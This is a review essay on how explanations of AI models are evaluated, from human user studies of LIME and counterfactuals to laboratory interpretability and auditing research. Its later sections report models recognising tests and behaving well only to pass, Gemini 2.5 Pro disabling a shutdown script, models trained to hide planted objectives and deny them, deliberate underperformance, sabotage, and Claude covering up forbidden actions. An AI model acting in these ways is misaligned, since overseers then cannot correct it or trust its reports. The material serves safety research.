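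The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they made 2,166 predictions. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In some tests, participants predicted the output for a new input. In others, they saw an input with its output and predicted how the model would respond to an edited version of that input.

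Hase and Bansal compared LIME with three other methods and a combination of all four. Anchor finds a rule such that the model very likely gives the same output whenever the rule applies. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits to the input that would reverse the output. The prototype method compares an input with a similar known case, but it isn't post hoc because it comes from a model built to explain itself. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output for 63% of the film reviews and 71% of the income records. The table gives the change in their accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points.

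| Method | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's effect on the income records was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal divided the results by type of test instead, prototypes significantly improved predictions about edited inputs, by 9.5 points. These were the only two significant results in 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold we would expect about one even if no method worked. But most estimates were uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

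One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows how an explanation can meet a functional standard and still not help. The network judged a review of a "bittersweet" film to be positive, and Anchor gave that word as the reason. Hase and Bansal then changed several words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and the output turned negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave participants no information about the edited one. Only seven of 13 participants predicted the change after seeing explanations from the various methods. To predict what an edit will do, people need to know which features the output depends on, and these may not include a feature that is enough to produce it.

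In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez relies on another experiment, which used a fictitious system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. Forty-five people without diabetes took part in three groups. One group saw the rule behind each piece of advice, such as a temperature above a certain threshold, another saw an example of an earlier situation, and the third saw no explanation. After 18 practice cases, they predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved their predictions. Rules did help people identify which factor had decided the advice. Rules also made people feel that they understood the system better, but this feeling did not correlate with how well they predicted its advice.

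Páez describes the result as a failure of counterfactuals and a partial success for rules. However, both kinds of explanation contrasted the advice with its alternative, so the experiment did not compare counterfactuals with rules. With about 15 people in each group, it may also have been too small to detect a moderate improvement. Páez uses this experiment and the saliency experiment to argue that people need a surrogate for the whole model, but no participant in either experiment received one. Testing his proposal would require comparing how well people with a surrogate and people with local explanations predict the same model's outputs.

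### Catching the model's mistakes

Doctors and loan officers want explanations partly so that they can overrule a model when it is wrong. In an early demonstration that explanations can help people do this, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and people trusted it less after seeing explanations. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that this was a simple classifier with an obvious bias.

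Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to catch. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. All participants saw the same apartments and predictions.

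In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its outputs. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them.

The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices. Knowing the weight lets people work out what the model will predict, but to reject the prediction they also have to notice the three bathrooms and realise that extra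 bathrooms add much less to the value of such a small apartment.

Information overload seems to have been the cause. In another experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. People who could see the weights also corrected the model better when they had made their own estimates first. A bank could likewise have loan officers record their own judgment before they see the model's.

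These experiments tested a model that people can read directly, as Rudin recommends, and not post hoc explanations. Such a model avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations, but people may still overlook its errors. A second part of the insulin experiment suggests a similar problem with explanations. Another 45 people had to choose the right dose with advice from a system that was correct in two thirds of the cases. Those who saw explanations followed the advice more often than those who did not, but did not make significantly more correct decisions. These results suggest that making a model less opaque is not enough to help people catch its errors, and that they also need a reason to look for them.

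### Whether ratings and prediction tasks forecast decisions

Experiments with real decisions are expensive, so researchers often ask people to predict the model's output or rate its explanations instead. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether these substitutes give the same results. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. In one experiment, 183 participants predicted the AI's decision. In another, participants made the decision themselves with the AI's advice. Each person saw two kinds of explanation: photographs of similar meals, and lists of the ingredients the AI had recognised. The researchers had the AI make some mistakes, such as taking apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

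People predicting the AI's decisions trusted and preferred the similar meals, while people making the decisions themselves trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. But the people making decisions were better at noticing the AI's mistakes when they saw the similar meals. A developer who asked users of the finished system which explanation they liked would have chosen the one that was worse for catching errors.

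Buçinca and colleagues think prediction tasks mislead because they force people to study explanations they might ignore in practice. Another possible reason is that the researchers told participants in the prediction task how much fat each meal contained, so nobody had to judge the meal for themselves. Either way, a prediction test is more informative about some users than others. An auditor investigating the bank's model has to study its behaviour closely, so predicting outputs is similar to her real work, but a loan officer with 50 applications to process may only glance at the explanation.

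In several experiments, users' ratings of explanations have been a poor guide to how well the explanations helped them predict a model's outputs. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in participants' predictive accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. They therefore had no evidence that ratings predicted accuracy, but could not rule out a modest relationship. Participants gave the combination of methods one of the highest ratings, but it hardly improved their predictions of the model's outputs on income data.

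Trust is also easy to manipulate. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias. Alqaraawi and colleagues discuss a study by Lai and Tan in which highlighting words in a review increased people's trust in a model's verdict, even when the words were chosen at random.

This affects what we can conclude from recent work on language models. Naveed and colleagues measured their shoppers' opinions of ChatGPT's explanations, including how much they seemed to help with decisions. A follow-up could give the shoppers reviews that the classifier had labelled, some of them wrongly, and count how many they judged correctly with each kind of explanation. Without such a test, we know from the high ratings that people liked the explanations, but not whether the explanations would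 make them better at spotting fake reviews.

### How seldom researchers test explanations on people

Páez cites a survey by Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, for the shortage of user studies. It found that only 36 of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included user studies. The papers proposed 100 different methods, but the inventors tested their own method on people in only 25 cases and compared it with another in only seven. Many of the user studies had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics, and the share of papers with user studies was falling as the field grew.

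Most developers relied on formal proxies instead. A common one is the number of features that a counterfactual changes, with fewer assumed to be better. According to Keane and colleagues, Förster and colleagues were the first to test this directly, and found that people preferred explanations with two or three changes to those with one. Another proxy is the distance between the original input and the counterfactual. Keane and colleagues knew of no user study showing which measure of distance matches people's sense of closeness. A counterfactual that is close to the original by such a measure can also be nonsensical, such as advice about a house with 2.312 rooms.

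Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended such proxies mainly for types of explanation that experiments with people had already validated. Keane and colleagues' figures suggest that researchers often used the proxies without doing the experiments. Their survey covers only one family of methods up to 2021, so it doesn't show how common user studies are today.

### Language models that explain themselves

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants, which makes much larger tests possible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could explain their own answers. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as observers.

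In a typical case, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains why. An observer sees the description and the answer, and predicts what the model will say about a second patient who differs in one or two respects. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers took both patients from real medical records, because invented changes can produce combinations that make no medical sense. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which also covered diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

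The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and $A$ is the observers' average accuracy with or without explanations. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is nine of the 30 points available, so the score is 30%. A negative score means the explanations mislead observers.

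All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 36.5%, which correspond to gains in accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Average scores by subject ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Larger models scored better within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

Even the best explanations achieved only about a third of the possible improvement, partly because models sometimes answer the same question differently, which no explanation could predict. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency limits Gemma-3-27B's score to 91%, but it scored 35%, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

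For the ten models with listed figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve. The men died both times, which suggests that the pedestrians' sex mattered more than the principle.

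### Prediction as a test of faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation's faithfulness by how much it improves an observer's predictions of the model's answers to similar questions. This measure is functional because the predictions are checked against the model's outputs, and pragmatic because the observer has to be able to use the explanation. A fluent explanation that misleads its readers scores poorly even if they are satisfied with it, and an accurate one that nobody can follow scores zero despite its fidelity.

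However, an explanation can help people predict a model's behavior without containing any information about the model. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark that measures how well explanations help to predict language models, warns that if a model usually answers correctly, an explanation that teaches the subject will improve predictions. This is true even if its writer knows nothing about the model's internals. The benchmark therefore tests predictions on inputs that differ systematically from the explained ones. This stops observers from succeeding by interpolating between known answers, but an explanation that teaches medicine, for example, would still help them predict answers about new kinds of patient.

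To address the problem, Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, then measured the score again. They averaged the results for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
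| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But another model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of the score reflects reasoning that the models share.

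The remaining tenth could arise without any insight into how the model reached a particular answer. A model that has learned to associate age with heart disease will tend to mention age in its explanations and to give it weight in its decisions. Its explanations would then predict its decisions better than another model's would, even if it had no access to the process that produced either. The other models were also given no information about the original except that it had produced the same answer as they had. With thousands of its answers, which an auditor could collect, they might have explained its decisions just as well.

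When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, not the one it had used. The explanation therefore fails a mechanistic criterion, but it can score very well on the predictive test. Someone who had never learned to add could use it to predict the model's answer to any sum the model gets right, while someone who could already add would gain nothing from it. The score depends on what the observer knew beforehand, as a pragmatic measure should, but neither observer would discover that the explanation misdescribes the model's computation.

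How much this matters depends on what people want from the explanation. An applicant who wants to know how the bank's model would treat a slightly different application can use any explanation that lets them predict this correctly. But someone would first have to repeat the experiment with people, since applicants may learn less from an explanation than a language model does, or be more easily persuaded by a wrong one. An auditor who suspects that a model is concealing its reasons has a harder problem. The models in this experiment had no obvious incentive to misreport how they decided, and Mayne and colleagues say it is unknown whether explanations that are faithful under these conditions would stay faithful if a model were trying to hide something.

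## What safety work on language models shows about the criteria

AI laboratories are a good place to test whether an explanation only needs to be useful or must also describe the model's computation correctly. Researchers who suspect that a model has a hidden behaviour can investigate it far more thoroughly than a loan applicant can investigate the model that assessed them. They can read the weights, change the model's internal activity and rerun it as often as they like. They also know what they want an explanation for, which is usually to find or remove an unwanted behaviour. Sometimes a colleague has planted the behaviour on purpose, so they can check whether the explanation is right.

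### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it gave up on complete reverse-engineering because the goal still seems far out of reach, and because the field's successes came from useful but very incomplete understanding. Models had also begun to do things that safety researchers had only predicted, such as recognising when they were being tested, which gave the team more pressing problems to study. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had already lowered his ambitions by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him. Wiblin summarised the view as being that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough if other techniques fill the gaps.

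The team considers a proxy task worth using only if success on it would make researchers more confident of progress towards the larger goal. It also tries the simplest methods first and aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey responded with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept. Researchers usually compute one as Tripathy and Buckmann did for race, by taking an average difference:

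$$v=\bar a_{+}-\bar a_{-}\qquad\qquad a'=a-c\,v$$

Here $\bar a_{+}$ is the average activity on inputs that involve the concept, and $\bar a_{-}$ is the average on inputs that don't. Subtracting $c$ times the vector from the activity $a$ weakens the concept. When Lindsey's team weakened the awareness of being tested in this way, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

Researchers did not need to know how Sonnet recognises a test to repair one that had stopped working. DeepMind's team counts the work as a success because of that repair, and describes it as using a model's internals for control rather than understanding.

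Other investigations don't need access to the model's internals. The team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. This tested the explanation functionally, because the researchers used it to predict how changing the prompt would affect the output. The explanation may not extend to other models, though. Palisade, another research group, found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

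### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These approximate a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$a\approx b+\sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, $z_i$ is how strongly that direction is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training makes the approximation close while keeping most of the $z_i$ at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction and try to name the concept it stands for. They hoped this would let them read any internal state as a short list of concepts.

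For a long time, the team judged its autoencoders by how small the approximation error was for a given number of active directions. This is a mechanistic criterion of a sort, but the team could not work out what a particular error meant. Zero error would have been ideal but was never likely, and the team could not tell from a slightly smaller error what anybody could do with the tool.

They learned much more from proxy tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few of the autoencoder's directions would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the internal activity, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge, and they did not outperform the simple steering vector in the Sonnet 4.5 case. The team mentions one counterexample, a comparison of classifiers for personal information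 in which autoencoders seemed better, though they did worse on the English-only data.

The team still thinks autoencoders are good for finding things nobody knew to look for. One discovery was that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. If researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead. The results are a good reason to distrust approximation error as a criterion, but not to stop looking inside models, since probes and steering vectors also use the internals.

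### Searching for a planted behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game to test whether investigators could uncover a model's hidden objective. It trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward signal and to conceal this, then had four teams investigate without telling them what to look for. Three teams found the objective. DeepMind's team admires the experiment but points out that the investigators had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, querying the models was not enough to identify which ones deliberately underperformed.

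People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used AI agents instead, which can start each game without knowing the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) then extended the test from one model to 56.

Sheshadri and colleagues started with copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. Further training taught them not to confess, with a milder version that used examples of discreet answers and a harsher one that also penalised confessions. Before this further training, the models trained on documents confessed about 51% of the time under questioning and those trained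 on conversations about 9%. After the harsher version, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Each tool was tested in 16 runs on each model, or 896 runs in total.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
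|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer that someone else began, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

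The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that do use them helped mainly with the easiest models, which had been trained on documents and received the milder training against confessing. On those models, the five internal tools succeeded in 46.9% of runs on average, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering lowered that average considerably, and the other four tools reached about 51%. After the harsher training, the internal tools did worse on average than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on those trained on conversations.

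Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one model, which had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. An agent that could only chat with the model found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With an autoencoder, the agent saw directions associated with AI governance, asked about that subject and found the behaviour in eight runs, but three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15. This fits DeepMind's view that autoencoders can suggest where to look, and it also shows why the team wants comparisons with simpler methods.

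### Why good tools often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the investigator agent. They ran each tool on a fixed set of inputs and had a language model judge whether its output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause was that the agent neglected a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did so. This tool reliably exposed some behaviours when a helper supplied the prompts, but the agent using it alone succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Another cause was that Petri's reports distracted the agents that had them. These agents questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from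 the reports. The agent also sometimes had the right evidence but failed to see what it meant. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to test cases, the autoencoder picked out directions about programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

The gap is good evidence for including the user in the standard. An output can contain accurate information about the model and still be useless to the investigator who has it, as Páez and Parker would expect. The gap also shows that the user needn't be human. Haiku is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, so a ranking of tools for one investigator may not hold for a better one.

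The success rates do not account for false accusations. Up to nine of the ten guesses in a successful run can be wrong, and because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the rates cannot show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But two models are too few to establish a low error rate, since a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs had also not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

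### Whether success carries over

The pragmatic strategy depends on proxies that track what people care about. DeepMind's team describes a poor proxy, a benchmark on which a lie detector could score perfectly by detecting only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", while missing strategic deception altogether. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways the proxy task and the goal could diverge, and to change the task when they do.

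Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to say in advance what their evidence can support. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, and apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association.** If some internal activity predicts refusal, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable from it. They can't conclude that the activity produces refusals.
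- **Intervention.** If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that it has this effect under the conditions they tested. They can't conclude that they have found the only mechanism, or that it will work against a new way of tricking the model.
- **Counterfactual.** For one prompt on which the model gave in, they can ask which change would have made it refuse. The answer covers that prompt, and extending it to others requires a model of how the parts cause one another.

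Evidence for one kind of claim isn't enough to establish another. Joshi and colleagues cite probes that predict a behaviour accurately even though steering along the same direction does not reliably change it. They also note that researchers often describe an autoencoder's directions as the model's own concepts, when the evidence shows only that the directions reconstruct the model's activity well.

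In the Sonnet 4.5 intervention, subtracting the vector certainly changed the model's behaviour on those tests, but this doesn't establish that the behaviour changed because the model no longer recognised them as tests. DeepMind's team raises the possibility that such a vector also contains concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it creates bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. They doubt that this happened here, but if it did, the 8% would be a side effect of the method and weak evidence of how Sonnet behaves with real users. One way to check is to subtract other vectors of the same size and see whether misaligned behaviour rises by as much. Anyone deciding whether to release the model would have reason to run this check, even though an engineer who only wanted a number above zero would not need it.

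*AuditBench* describes a method that worked well on some models but not on others. Having the model continue raw text, with a helper's prompts, exposed the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the easiest models. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the harsher training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance. A laboratory that had tested its tools only on models trained on documents would have been much too confident in them.

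Joshi and colleagues present causal inference as a complement to the pragmatic approach, and DeepMind's team accepts correctly predicting an intervention's effect as a proxy task. The two sides differ mostly over how much a researcher must establish about why a method works before relying on it in a new setting.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The mistake was to run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for how many would succeed by chance.

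Interpretability methods can produce similar errors. In the paper's demonstration, a version of the language model BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Its internal activity still correlated with whether the reviews were positive, and a probe could use that activity to predict whether they were positive better than chance. Other researchers have found apparently meaningful autoencoder directions in networks with random weights.

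The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a probe identifies positive reviews 80% of the time in a trained network, where guessing would give 50%. If it reaches 70% in random networks, training accounts for only ten of the 30 points. Comparing the trained network with $B$ random ones gives a p-value no smaller than

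$$p_{\min}=\frac{1}{B+1}$$

so 20 random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 5%. This is cheap, because nobody has to train them.

The paper supports judging explanations by what they are for, but argues that a test of usefulness can also produce dead salmons if it has no such comparison and no estimate of uncertainty. *AuditBench*, for example, includes no harmless models. But measuring usefulness did expose a false explanation in the same experiment. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. A person might have found those confessions convincing, but the agents that received them did much worse than agents with chat alone.

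Even with these checks, different explanations can pass the same tests, because a network may contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. This may not matter to someone who wants to predict the output, but someone who wants to remove the behaviour may disable one pathway only for another to take over. The paper recommends using richer interventions to separate the candidate explanations and reporting all that remain.

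### The case for understanding the whole network

Some dangers have no proxy task yet. DeepMind's team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that might reason in internal vectors instead of words, but it is too unsure what such models will look like to study the problem productively. A commenter on the team's post objected more generally that nobody could have planned the great scientific breakthroughs around their uses, since Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen what their theories would lead to. The team concedes that this might be right and wants part of the field to follow its curiosity, but argues that too many researchers already do because they enjoy it.

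Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, predicts that understanding will lose out if people judge it by metrics. Methods that use a model's internals have to compete with methods that don't and that need fewer resources, so the projects that survive will be those that improved a metric. His example is a tool from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which translates a model's internal activity into English. He quotes its developers' warning that the translator might describe structure that isn't in the activity. Yogesh thinks the tool could therefore fail both as an explanation and as a safety measure. That seems too harsh if an investigator uses the tool's reports as leads and checks them, as the agent did with the autoencoder's hints about regulation, but it is a serious worry if a laboratory relies on unchecked reports to monitor a model.

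Others think the pragmatists gave up too early. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that networks are much more orderly than the field believed. He realised that one neuron responds to a V shape, though researchers had long cited its responses to both cats and cars as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He argues that each explained neuron makes its neighbours easier to explain, so understanding the whole network may be easier than isolating a vague concept like deception.

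In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi considers this work important but rejects the more excited reactions, partly because the 90% isn't comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%. Explaining behaviour also takes much more than naming neurons. If 3% of neurons are unexplained, a computation that uses 50 chosen at random has only about a 22% chance of avoiding all the unexplained ones. Cammarata himself calls it highly speculative that this approach might be most of what safety researchers need. If it turns out to be, though, DeepMind's main reason for changing course will be much weaker.

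### Where the laboratories stood in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic research on how models think and how their training generalises.

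The best tools in *AuditBench* worked from outside the model, but Lindsey expects such tools to get worse as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team is therefore working on monitors that read internal activity. The *AuditBench* result and Lindsey's expectation can both be correct, because Sheshadri and colleagues tested planted behaviours in a much older model. But a laboratory that kept only the tools with the best current scores might discard ones it will soon need.

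Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, and that one of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs.

Lindsey's team also investigates incidents in which Claude has done something harmful, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An explanation that only predicts the model's behaviour is not enough, because several internal causes could have led to the same act and might need different remedies. The investigator is looking for the actual cause, so an explanation is useful only if it accurately describes the model's computation.
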